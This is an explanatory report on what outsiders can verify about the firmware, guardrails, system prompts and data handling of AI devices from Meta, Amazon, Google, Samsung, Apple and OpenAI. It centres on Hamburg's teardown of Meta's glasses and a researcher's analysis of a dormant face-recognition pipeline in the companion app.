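# AI devices from large technology companies and what outsiders can verify about their firmware, guardrails and hidden instructions

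## What decides how an AI device behaves?

An AI device is a consumer product with an AI assistant, either as its main function or as a built-in feature. Large technology companies sell or plan to sell glasses, speakers, home displays and phones with such assistants. When the owner speaks, the device sends the words, and sometimes a picture, to an AI model, which produces an answer. Most of the software is closed, meaning that the company that wrote it does not publish it. Much of it also runs on the company's servers, so the owner never has a copy.

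Camera glasses are a convenient example because they have most of the parts that the other devices have. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) defines smart glasses as frames that people can wear in public like ordinary eyewear, that leave the surroundings visible, that carry sensors, and that either compute on board or connect to a phone or the cloud. Worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled year on year in each half of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in the paper. Meta (2026) says millions of people use its AI glasses every day.

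When Meta brought visual questions to its British customers in April 2025, it gave the example of a wearer in Westminster who asks "Hey Meta, What am I looking at?" and hears that the view is of Westminster Bridge and Big Ben (Meta, 2025). On its help page for the feature, Meta explains that the glasses send a photo to Meta's cloud, where AI processes it, and then play an audio response. That explanation is accurate but leaves out most of the places where somebody can change the answer.

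### In the glasses

An AI device's behavior depends first on its sensors. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, have a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, two speakers and 32 gigabytes of storage, according to the hardware table in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026). These parts limit what the glasses can take in, and only a new product changes them. The owner can read the list of parts on the box, but it is harder to see what the sensors pick up from moment to moment. *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that the French data protection authority, CNIL, prepared for the G7 regulators, notes that wearers rarely get the raw sensor data and mostly see it after an app has interpreted it.

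Firmware, the software stored in a device that operates its chips, sensors, radios and lights, controls when the sensors run. In Meta's AI glasses, it must first detect the words "Hey Meta". PPC Land (2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a pair apart, tested them and found that the phrase worked almost exclusively when the wearer spoke it. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". The glasses still record when they wake by mistake. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company labels such recordings "false wakes" and deletes them within 90 days of detecting the error.

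Next, software has to decide whether the question needs a picture. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that in early 2024 the wearer had to ask for a picture explicitly, with "look and tell me", but late that year Meta updated the assistant to infer from the question whether to use the camera. After that, "what kind of plant is this?" was enough, with no change to the hardware. UploadVR points out that the update made accidental pictures far more likely, because a misheard wake phrase could now end in a photo. Meta does not specify on its help page whether the glasses, the phone or the server decides whether to take a picture.

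The firmware also runs the white light on the front of the frame, which is meant to tell other people that the camera is in use. The light is a guardrail, meaning any measure that should stop a device or its assistant from doing something. Refusals and content filters are also guardrails. The light has no off switch, and Meta says the camera stops working if the glasses detect that something is blocking the light. *Meta's smart glasses will now disable the camera* (Bhatia, 2026) reported that a mandatory update in July 2026 extended this safeguard to lights that someone has physically damaged. Outlook Business then reported a further update, which stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through. Meta changed this guardrail twice in quick succession on glasses that people already owned.

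Few people other than the maker can do this, because devices of this kind commonly accept only signed software, which carries a cryptographic mark that lets the device refuse any version its maker did not approve. Whether the owner notices a change depends on what the maker chooses to announce. Meta publicised both changes to the light, but its *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list only "general enhancements" and fixes for "various issues" under version 20, dated November 12, 2025. An owner who read that entry would learn that the firmware had changed, but not how.

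### In the phone

Meta's glasses depend on the Meta AI app. This is a companion app, a phone app that an owner uses to set up a device and that often connects it to the company's servers. The Meta AI app gives the owner more control than any other part of the chain. In a support reply on its community forum, Meta told an owner that visual questions work only if the "Camera Use" setting is on in the app and the phone's operating system lets the app use the camera. The company that makes the operating system can therefore affect whether the glasses answer a visual question.

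Other settings control what data leaves the owner's devices. According to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*, some features, such as sending a photo by voice, can store photos and videos in Meta's cloud for 30 days, and the owner can turn off this cloud processing. During setup, the owner also chooses in the app whether to share what Meta calls "Additional Data", which includes information such as performance and reliability data.

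After the reply, the owner can open the app and see the request, the photo and the response. This record is useful, but the company designed it. The Hamburg investigators found a more detailed log. According to PPC Land, it tracks each voice command through four states (listening, processing, finished processing, inactive) and stores the text that the assistant read aloud. The log groups everything that happened on Meta's side under "processing".

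### On the server

Before a model receives the photo, the system has to establish which features the owner has. A company can control this with a remote switch, a setting on its servers that turns a feature on or off in devices already sold. Meta does not describe its switches, but its releases suggest that it uses them. Visual questions became available to British owners on a particular day, in glasses that some had bought long before. Meta's release notes for August 2025 list a photo-restyling feature as available across the United States except in Texas and Illinois. In an announcement for its display glasses, Meta tells owners who do not yet see an update to check back soon.

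Owners are less likely to notice a changed default than a new feature, unless the company tells them. On April 29, 2025, Meta emailed owners of its smart glasses to say that AI features, including "Meta AI with camera", would now be on by default, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). The rules can also differ by region for identical hardware. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that owners in the United States can no longer refuse to let Meta store their voice recordings in its cloud, while owners in the European Union still can.

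The model then receives the photo, the words and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's words and that the user does not normally see. These instructions could, for example, tell a model to keep spoken replies short, or to describe strangers without guessing who they are. The company can change them by editing text, without new firmware or a new model, and can give different instructions to different groups of owners. An owner might notice that the assistant had become terser or more cautious, but could not tell whether the company had edited the prompt or changed the model.

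The model is the trained system that turns all this into an answer, and Meta can replace it too. In June 2026 it began switching glasses people already owned to a model called Muse Spark. Meta promised owners of its display glasses smarter answers and a "clearer understanding of what you're looking at", which implies that the same question about the same view may now get a different answer. *WhatsAI* (2025) describes a system for blind and low-vision users that keeps the frame and camera of Meta's Ray-Bans but uses other generative models to answer, because the built-in assistant was closed to modification.

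Companies commonly add filters, which are separate programs that check the picture, the question or the model's draft reply and block some of them. If the wearer asks about a person and the assistant says it cannot help, the cause could be the model's training, the system prompt or a filter. All three can produce the same wording, so the wearer cannot tell from the refusal which one would have to change, or who would have to change it.

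Last, software turns the text into speech and the glasses play it. This is one of the easier steps to check, since the wearer can compare the voice with the text in the app. According to Meta's voice notice, the company stores voice recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year, and trained reviewers listen to some of them. Contractors also see some of the pictures. Meta says it filters these first, for example by blurring faces, but UploadVR reports that reviewers in Kenya told two Swedish newspapers that the filter misses things. The filter protects people from the reviewers and doesn't affect what the assistant says to the wearer.

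### Models on the device and models on a server

An AI device's behaviour depends a good deal on where its model runs. The first Ray-Ban Meta has a 160 mAh battery, roughly a thirtieth of the capacity of a large phone's, which could not sustain the computing needed for a model that can discuss any photo. Smaller jobs can run on the glasses themselves. Meta's display glasses caption phone calls entirely on the device, according to Meta's release notes. *OpenGlass* (2026), which presents eyewear that runs its own vision model, cites earlier work that fitted a low-power processor into a Ray-Ban Stories frame to recognise objects in real time. It contrasts such designs with the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which relies heavily on the phone and the cloud.

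A model on the device stays the same until new software arrives. It can work without a connection, and a researcher who obtains the file can, in principle, examine it or run the same test on it repeatedly. A model on a server can change between one question and the next, and two owners who ask at the same moment may reach different versions. An outsider sees only its inputs and outputs. A claim of on-device processing can also be hard to confirm. The obvious test is to disconnect the network, but that doesn't work for phone call captions because the call itself needs the network.

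Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, says in *Smart glasses* that the transfer of data to the cloud "often escapes the user's attention".

### Three questions and the transparency gap

People who ask whether an AI device is trustworthy are usually asking several things at once. It helps to separate them:

- What does the device record and send?
- What does it refuse or allow?
- What standing instructions does it follow?

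Sensors, firmware and the app determine most of what the device records and sends, but the company's servers determine how long the data stays there. Refusals and permissions are built in at every stage, from the light on the frame to the filter on the server. The company controls almost all of a cloud assistant's standing instructions. Evidence about one of these areas is therefore of little use in judging the others. Measuring network traffic may show that a photo left the phone, but not why the assistant declined to name the person in it. A leaked system prompt would not show whether Meta deletes recordings from false wakes on time.

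The transparency gap is the difference between what a company says about a device's firmware, guardrails and hidden instructions and what an outsider can check. When the gap is wide, the company's statements may all be true, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

Outsiders can check much of how the recording light behaves by testing a pair of glasses. Meta responded to the Swedish report by saying that the light always comes on when the glasses capture imagery, and UploadVR accepted this as true. But the Hamburg investigators found that on second-generation glasses the light stays dark when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings, according to PPC Land. Meta's July 2026 explanation is narrower, saying that the light blinks when the glasses capture content "for your gallery". So when a wearer asks "What am I looking at?", a person in front of them may see no light while a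 photo of that person goes to Meta's servers.

Claims that a feature is absent are harder to verify. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses* instructs shop staff to tell customers that Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses have no facial recognition technology. The Hamburg team found empty database tables with names such as "face_group" in the companion app and concluded that no facial recognition was running when they tested, which is a weaker claim than the one staff are told to make. How long Meta keeps data is even harder to verify, because outsiders have no way to measure it. Meta (2025) says in its disclosure on data generated by the glasses that it decides case by case how long it needs to keep such data.

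### Why open firmware would answer only part of it

One remedy is to make companies publish their firmware. If Meta did so, and outsiders could confirm that the glasses on sale run exactly that code, they could work out when the microphones and camera switch on, what makes the light blink and what the glasses send to the phone. That would answer most of a bystander's question about whether the glasses can film in secret.

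Publishing the firmware would leave the wearer's question largely open, because it would not include the system prompt, the model that recognised Big Ben or the filter that might have blocked the reply. Where a feature depends on a remote switch, the code could show that the switch exists and what each position does, but not which position the company has chosen today for a particular owner in Illinois. Opening the companion app as well would expose more of the settings and more of what the phone transmits, but not what happens to the photo once it enters the company's data centre. Checking that requires evidence from the servers, such as remote attestation, a cryptographic statement from a computer's hardware about which software it is running.

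## Which AI devices do the large companies sell or plan, and what have they said about them?

As of December 2026, Meta, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Apple all sell AI devices, and OpenAI is developing one. The companies advertise prices and features in detail, and most describe some privacy controls. They publish much less about firmware, system prompts and what their assistants refuse to do.

### Meta

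Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns both. The partners presented new models on September 23, 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026).

*All-Seeing AI*, an article from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, puts sales of Meta's smart glasses at seven million pairs in 2025, up from two million in 2024. The increase was probably steeper, because in February 2025 EssilorLuxottica gave two million as the total since Ray-Ban Meta went on sale in October 2023, so sales in 2024 alone must have been lower.

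Manufacturers shipped 4.2 million AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier, and 3.4 million of them were Meta's, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That growth rate implies that all makers together shipped fewer than two million pairs in the first half of 2025. If Omdia's shipment figures are comparable with Meta's sales figure of seven million pairs for 2025, Meta sold at least five million of those pairs in the second half of that year, more than it shipped in the first half of 2026.

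Sales growth for the Ray-Ban glasses slowed in the third quarter of 2026 compared with earlier in the year, according to *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story published by KSL. EssilorLuxottica published its wearables revenue for the first time that quarter, reporting €486 million, up from €402 million a year earlier. The category also includes its Nuance hearing devices, so the revenue from glasses alone is unknown. Wearables made up about 6.5% of the €7.486 billion in group revenue reported in EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026).

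Besides including the recording light, Meta asks wearers in its guidelines to make it clear when they are recording and not to film in places such as changing rooms and toilets. RTÉ points out that this leaves the responsibility with the wearer, and found no suggestion that Meta would punish someone who ignored the guidelines or limit what their glasses can do. Outsiders can't learn from rules of this kind how the glasses themselves behave.

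The Kenyan reviewers were among the few people outside Meta who could describe what reaches its servers. Their employer, Sama, has since lost its contract with Meta, according to the article. Meta says the decision was unrelated to the reviewers' complaints about intimate pictures.

### Amazon

Amazon has many more devices in use. In February 2025 it reported more than 600 million Alexa devices, including Echo speakers and displays and other products with the assistant built in. That month it also announced Alexa+, a generative AI version of Alexa, and a year later it opened the service to everyone in the United States. Alexa+ uses Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, which run on servers. The Echo models Amazon introduced in autumn 2025 have chips for smaller jobs, such as detecting the wake word.

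A month after announcing Alexa+, Amazon removed a privacy setting from Echo speakers that people already owned. The setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", made the speaker convert speech to text itself, so that Amazon received the text of a request but not the audio. Amazon emailed the owners who used the setting to say it would stop working on March 28, 2025. The company said it was removing the setting because its new generative AI features depended on the processing power of its cloud.

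This cannot have affected many people, because the setting worked only in English, in the United States, and on three models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15). Amazon still let owners choose "Don't save recordings", and says that it then deletes each recording after processing the request. Choosing this option disables the feature that lets Alexa tell members of a household apart by voice.

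However, the two settings differ in how well outsiders can check them. Sound takes up far more data than text, so a researcher could monitor an Echo's network traffic and get some idea of whether it was keeping recordings at home, even without decrypting the traffic. Deletion happens on Amazon's servers, where outsiders can't check it. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honor parents' deletion requests. Amazon disputed this but paid $25 million to settle.

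Meta's American customers lost a similar choice over their voice recordings. The hardware stayed the same in both cases, but people who had bought an Echo or a pair of glasses partly for that control had no way to keep it.

Echo speakers have a button that Amazon says electronically disconnects the microphones. It is easier to examine than the speakers' other controls because an engineer can open a speaker and trace the circuit.

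Amazon also owns Bee, a startup it agreed to buy in July 2025. Bee makes an inexpensive wristband that listens to the wearer's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. The company says it transcribes speech as it arrives and does not keep the audio. As with the promise about Echo recordings, the wearer cannot observe the processing. The privacy of people talking to the wearer also depends on this promise, and they may not know that the wristband is listening.

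### Google and Samsung

In October 2025 Google began to replace its older Assistant with Gemini on home speakers and displays, including devices people bought years earlier. It also announced a new Google Home Speaker, priced at $99.99, for spring 2026. The conversational model runs on Google's servers. Google does not publish unit sales for its speakers.

Google is also returning to smart glasses, more than a decade after its first attempt failed. It is developing them with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, using Android XR, its operating system for glasses and headsets. In December 2025 it described one design that answers only by voice and another with a small display in the lens. Both work with a phone. As of late October 2026, Google planned to launch its Gemini glasses by the end of the year, according to KSL.

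Samsung has sold an Android XR headset, the Galaxy XR, since October 2025. It is also working with Google on glasses, and responsibility for these could be harder to trace than for Meta's because Google supplies the operating system and the assistant, while a hardware partner builds the device. Someone who wants to know what makes a recording light come on might need answers from both companies. Google publishes much of the source code for ordinary Android, but manufacturers add closed components, and these often operate the cameras and lights.

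Samsung added a setting to its phones in 2024 that resembles the one Amazon later withdrew. It lets owners limit Galaxy AI to processing on the phone, which disables the features that need a server. An outsider can test part of this by monitoring the data the phone sends, if other apps' traffic doesn't obscure the result.

### Apple

Apple announced HomeView, a home display built around its Siri AI assistant, on October 13, 2026, and lists it as on sale from November 13. *Apple Unveils HomeView* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that the tabletop and wall-mounted versions each cost $299 and have an A18 chip. Apple has not brought the display to the European Union because Siri AI is not available there. That may also mean the display gets less scrutiny, since European data protection authorities have done some of the most detailed work on Meta's glasses.

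Apple says on its product page that HomeView, a shared display, recognizes up to six people. *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* (Charlton, 2026) reports that each of them gets a separate home screen and that personal content stays private to that person, while everyone, including guests, can use shared photo albums and music. Voorhees reports that the display also requires the user's paired iPhone or iPad to be nearby and recently unlocked before it shows messages or calendars. Buyers can test this guardrail at home with two people and two phones.

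Face and voice recognition are harder to check. According to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Explains How HomeView Protects Camera and Microphone Data*, Apple says it protects them with Secure Exclaves, parts of the system isolated from the main operating system, and links camera and microphone access to privacy indicators. The isolation is meant to stop an attacker who takes over the main operating system from also reaching the protected data. It does not protect against a change Apple makes itself, because Apple writes and signs the software both inside and outside the exclaves.

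Apple may be planning to let HomeView work as a home security camera, though it had not announced this. An X user known as pdfu found text describing the feature in a forthcoming version of the display's software, 27.2. According to *Apple HomeView is getting ready to teach Google's Pixel Tablet a home* (Siddiqui, 2026), the text lists four settings: off, detecting activity, streaming, and streaming with recording allowed. The camera could behave differently when the household is at home, away or asleep. A green indicator and a chime would alert people in the room when someone opened the live feed or a recording began, and other household members would be notified if anyone changed the security settings.

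These safeguards are fairly strong on paper. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommended noticeable lights or sounds for smart glasses, and the planned mode would have both. The text shows that Apple was preparing the mode, but not that Apple will release it or that the chime will always sound. The discovery also shows that outsiders can read some of HomeView's software, and that an update could turn a display bought for recipes and video calls into a surveillance camera.

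Apple has not fully explained which requests HomeView processes itself. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini and would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed for outside inspection. Apple states on the product page that "usage limits may apply" to Siri AI, which suggests that some of the processing takes place outside the display.

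There are no useful sales figures for HomeView yet. Apple's wearables division had sales of more than $36.5 billion in 2025, according to RTÉ, but that total combines watches, headphones, its smart speaker and accessories. RTÉ also mentions rumors that Apple would announce glasses as early as September 2026. No glasses appear in Apple's list of Apple Intelligence announcements up to the day HomeView went on sale.

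### OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed that it is making a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, but it has confirmed very little about what the device is. It announced in 2025 that it was buying Ive's hardware startup, io, for $6.5 billion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the device "simple, beautiful, and playful". Court filings established that it is not a wearable or an in-ear device, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker with moving* (2026). When Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, OpenAI said it was building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple".

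The more specific descriptions come from journalists' unnamed sources. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker with a camera, due in early 2027, and that it would learn about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI was also working on a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

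*OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker built to feel* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's July report of a portable, screenless speaker with a rechargeable battery and mechanical parts that move on their own to make it seem alive. It would control home appliances, answer questions, respond to messages, and use personal information such as emails to learn about its owner. In August, Bloomberg described the device as doughnut-shaped, about the size of a hockey puck, and priced at $300 to $400. According to TechSpot, the moving parts would show when it was responding, and lights would show when it was listening. Bloomberg also expected a launch in 2027.

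Two news organizations have separately reported the camera and the 2027 launch, which makes those details more credible. The moving parts and the price come from Bloomberg. Any of this could change before the device goes on sale.

OpenAI has already sold one piece of hardware, a $230 keypad called Codex Micro for controlling its coding agent. It reached customers in July 2026, but as an accessory for programmers it shows little about how the company would handle a camera in a living room.

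OpenAI does not appear to have published a privacy design for the speaker. The reported listening lights would be a partial guardrail, but the reports do not describe a light for the camera, a way to disconnect the microphones, or what happens to pictures of visitors. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave in general, but it was not written for a device that can watch a room while drawing on its owner's email. These omissions matter more if the reports are right, because the speaker would then collect more kinds of personal information than an ordinary Echo does.

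### What the companies have made public

The table compares the six companies. "Firmware source" means the complete code for a device. Many manufacturers release the parts that open-source licenses require them to share, but these rarely include the code that runs the sensors and lights. A "partial" guardrail policy describes some controls but doesn't fully explain what the assistant will refuse.

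"Nothing found" does not mean that nothing exists. The entries for Amazon, Samsung and Google's speakers are the least certain because they are not based on a new search of those companies' documents.

| Company and devices | Where the model runs | Firmware source | Device's system prompt | Guardrail policy | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses | Mostly Meta's servers; smaller jobs on the glasses | Nothing found | Nothing found | Partial: recording light, guidelines for wearers | Hamburg's data protection commissioner |
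| Amazon: Echo with Alexa+, Bee | Mostly servers; wake word on the Echo | Nothing found | Nothing found | Partial: microphone button, recording settings | Older Echo models only |
| Google: home speakers, planned glasses | Speakers: Google's servers. Glasses: nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Older speakers only |
| Samsung: Galaxy phones, planned glasses | Phones: on the phone and on servers. Glasses: nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Partial: on-device setting for phones | Nothing found |
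| Apple: HomeView | On Apple's devices and servers; exact split not found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Partial: privacy indicators, household access | HomeView: nothing found. An older HomePod only |
| OpenAI: planned speaker | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found for the speaker | Not yet on sale |

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) tested older speakers from Amazon, Google and Apple by playing television dialogue to them and recording when they activated by mistake. The method would still work on today's speakers, but the companies have since replaced the assistants it tested. The most recent detailed examination that outsiders have published of any device in the table covers Meta's glasses.

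## What have outside investigations of smart glasses found, and where did they have to stop?

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, published that examination on September 10, 2026. His office supervises Meta's services in Germany. The 53-page study deals mainly with the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer from 2023. According to *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026), the team included specialists in social networks, technical data protection and AI law.

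In 2026, a security researcher and the magazine WIRED examined the companion app for Meta's glasses, Dutch officials tested six models of smart glasses, and two Swedish newspapers spoke to workers who had looked at wearers' pictures.

### How the Hamburg team worked

According to PPC Land, the team found a Qualcomm processor and a memory chip from the Chinese manufacturer BIWIN inside the frame. They tried to read the memory chip directly to see what the glasses store without relying on Meta's software, but the chip had no contact points they could reach and standard adapters did not work with it. They therefore could not compare the contents of the memory with what the app shows the owner. Reading the chip might also have given them a copy of the firmware, though a copy alone would not have been easy to interpret.

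The investigators learned more from the companion app. They ran it on a Google Pixel 7 with Android 13, unpacked its code, examined its saved files and intercepted its traffic with Meta's servers. Encryption hid the content of most of that traffic. An interceptor can usually still see when a phone sends encrypted data, roughly how much, and to which server, but not whether the data is a picture of a menu or of a stranger.

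The team decrypted one channel, which carried diagnostic data. Every time the app synchronized, it sent Meta the phone's model, the versions of its operating system and kernel (the system's core), and an identifier that stayed the same across sessions. Details like these let a company recognize a particular phone, but they don't show what the glasses had seen or heard.

The investigators also asked Meta for data, as anyone in the European Union can do under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They filed a first request through Meta's Account Center on March 24, 2026, and obtained a second export, with device and data logs, between April 16 and 24. The exports showed some of what Meta's servers held about the test account, but Meta compiled them, and the team had no other copy to check for missing logs.

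### When the recording light comes on

On the first-generation glasses, the light on the front flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo, and alternates between dim and bright while they record a video. On the second generation, the light alternates between off and bright during a video, a stronger contrast that the Hamburg team found somewhat easier to notice.

People near the wearer get much less warning when the wearer uses the AI assistant. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the first-generation light glows only weakly when the wearer asks the assistant to translate a menu or identify a building. The second-generation light stays dark, so the newer glasses warn people better about videos but worse about pictures sent to the assistant. This is probably a design decision, given Meta's narrower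 explanation of the light in July.

Even when the light is on, people may not see it. The team found it practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Only people close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the frame could regularly tell that the glasses were recording.

The study's best-known finding, that the light is hard to see in the sun, would be stronger if the team had described its method more fully. Nicolaus notes that the study does not specify the distances and angles at which the investigators checked the light. Another researcher could confirm the finding, but could not repeat the test under the same conditions or calculate how far away a person has to be before missing the light.

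The missing measurements matter because another German authority, the Federal Network Agency, disagrees. It can ban devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret recording, and in 2017 it used this power against a talking doll called Cayla. The agency currently sees no grounds for banning smart glasses because the light makes recordings noticeable (Nicolaus, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, 2026). It told Reuters that people may own, import and sell such glasses as long as something like a light clearly signals a recording (Schäfer, *Ray-Ban Meta*). It also said it was watching the market but not investigating any specific violation.

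The two authorities may disagree about what people can see, or about how noticeable a light must be to count as a warning. Tests could settle the first disagreement by having volunteers stand at set distances and angles, indoors and outdoors, and say when they notice the light. The second is a matter of legal interpretation, which no test of the glasses would resolve.

The tests published so far support the Hamburg team's finding. Schäfer reports that the Dutch consumer organization Consumentenbond did its own testing and also concluded that the light was not noticeable enough. Consumentenbond is not neutral, because it wants the EU to ban the glasses, but it reached this conclusion separately from the Hamburg team.

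Journalists at the German broadcaster SWR also documented two cases in which someone allegedly used smart glasses to film women secretly, one beside the Alster lake in Hamburg and one at the Oktoberfest in Munich. Nicolaus says such recordings end up on Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. The two cases don't show how often this happens, or whether the light was on and the women didn't notice it.

### What happens when someone covers the light

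The Hamburg team found two weaknesses in the safeguard that disables the camera when something blocks the light. Some coverings hid the light from other people without triggering the sensor. The glasses also checked for a covering only when a video started, so they kept recording if the wearer covered the light afterward.

Meta has since fixed the second weakness. On September 23, less than two weeks after the Hamburg study appeared, TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reported an independent test in which the updated glasses stopped recording whenever the tester covered the light. That result concerns when the glasses check the sensor, so it does not rule out coverings that the sensor fails to detect. That problem may be harder to fix with an update.

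Meta's guidelines forbid wearers from tampering with the recording light, and the company has taken legal action against businesses that sell accessories for hiding it. These measures may discourage some people. The guardrail depends partly on them because the hardware alone cannot guarantee that others can tell when the glasses are recording.

The light is nevertheless a good example of what outsiders can achieve without seeing any code. Investigators described a fault that anyone with a pair of the glasses could observe, Meta changed the firmware, and another tester confirmed the change. The confirmation applies only to the version tested, so someone would have to repeat the test after each update.

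### What Hamburg concluded about wearers

In a 2025 case about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment of filming. The Hamburg team concluded that a small white light does not convey those facts, even to somebody who sees it, and that wearers would need to add a sign or a spoken warning.

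In practice few wearers will do this, so the team concluded that they are rarely allowed to record people other than family and friends. A blind person who needs the glasses to find their way or recognize objects might have a strong enough reason, but the team would decide case by case. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. The team accepts that this could cover a grandparent filming a birthday party, but compares a commuter wearing the glasses on a train to someone with a body camera.

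If a wearer has not opted out of AI training, Meta can use the wearer's interactions to develop its models. The Hamburg team considers the wearer and Meta jointly legally responsible for other people's data in that situation, even though the wearer controls little of what happens to a picture. The team also found that Meta would generally lack a legal basis for using that data.

Meta may disagree, and in a related case in May 2025 a Cologne court allowed it to train models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The Hamburg team replies that those users had an account, had chosen to publish the posts and had a chance to object. A stranger whom the glasses happen to capture has done none of this. Meta does let such people object, but the objection does not cover data it has already collected, and the process is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out. The investigators could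 not tell from the teardown or the app which strangers' pictures, if any, Meta had used for training.

### Two records of the same question

The Hamburg team found that Meta keeps two records of what a wearer asks, and that deleting one leaves the other in place. The app's chat history contains the conversation with the assistant, and a "Voice Activity Log" in a different menu contains the same queries. An owner who clears the chat history might reasonably believe the questions are gone, but has to find and clear the log as well.

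When the team tested the app in autumn 2025, owners could not delete all their chats at once. Meta added a button for this only in a spring 2026 update. If owners withdraw their consent to the storage of voice recordings, Meta stops saving new ones but keeps the old ones until the owners delete them separately. The app's "Data & Privacy" section, where most people would look first, only lets owners export their data. The setting for voice recordings is several menus deep, under the device's settings.

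Any patient owner could check this without special equipment. The evidence is useful because it shows that a control Meta gives to owners does less than its name suggests. The investigators could not verify the deletion itself, which happens on Meta's servers.

### Empty tables for faces

The Hamburg team did not expect to find the empty face tables in the companion app. Table names such as "face_low_confidence_pair" suggest software that sorts pictures by the people in them and keeps a list of uncertain matches.

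The team distinguished face detection from face recognition. Detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and Meta uses it to cover faces with a circle before storing some images locally. Recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with those of known people, and the GDPR treats data used in this way as especially sensitive. The investigators confirmed only detection, but they interpreted the tables as groundwork that would let Meta activate recognition later.

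Empty tables are weak evidence of a plan. They may be left over from an abandoned feature, or they may be meant for grouping photos of the same person without identifying that person by name. An outsider could not have told which explanation was right from the Hamburg evidence alone. By the time the study appeared, however, other researchers had found much more in the same app.

### NameTag

The companion app had contained face-recognition components since January 2026. On June 4, WIRED and a security researcher who writes as Buchodi both reported on them. The feature has become known as NameTag, a name used in the code.

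*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) describes version 273.0.0.21 of the Android app. The pipeline used three AI models, all of which ran on the phone. The first found faces in a picture, and the second cropped and straightened each face. The third, by far the largest at 96 megabytes, turned the face into a list of 2,048 numbers that serves as a kind of fingerprint. All three resemble published open-source designs, although the third was more than twice the size of the public version and produced a longer list.

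The app then compared the new fingerprint with those in a database on the phone. It used cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For fingerprints *u* and *v*, the similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A result of 1 means that the fingerprints point in exactly the same direction. Two photos of one person should score close to 1, and photos of different people should score lower. The app scaled each fingerprint to a length of 1, so the bottom of the fraction drops out and the comparison is very quick, even for a phone.

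Buchodi ran the whole process twice, using a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. In one run, with an empty database, the app found no match, showed nothing to the user, and saved the cropped face with its fingerprint in a folder called "NameTagsPending". For the other run, Buchodi put a single fingerprint in the database. A notification appeared with the title "Person recognized" and the text "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the app saved nothing in the folder.

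This is much stronger evidence than a table with a suggestive name, because the parts fitted together. The database took lists of exactly the length that the third model produced, a match led to a name, and Meta had already written the notification. Many apps detect faces, for example to focus a camera, and Buchodi says that finding such models on a phone does not on its own prove that an app recognizes anyone.

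The folder of unmatched faces kept its contents when the phone restarted. The app did not encrypt them, although other apps could not normally open the folder. Each fingerprint took up only 8,192 bytes, so a thousand would need about eight megabytes, less than a few photos. If Meta had switched the feature on in this form, the app would have kept biometric records of the people it could not identify, most of whom would presumably have been strangers to the wearer. Buchodi points out that someone who wanted to identify people later, once a name became available, would collect the same data.

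### What Buchodi did not show

Buchodi started the recognition software by hand and gave it a test photo. No pair of glasses identified a passerby in the experiment. The feature did not appear in the app on an ordinary account, and that version of the app lacked the screen that should have opened when a user tapped the notification. Buchodi described the apparatus as "assembled and functional, gated by Meta".

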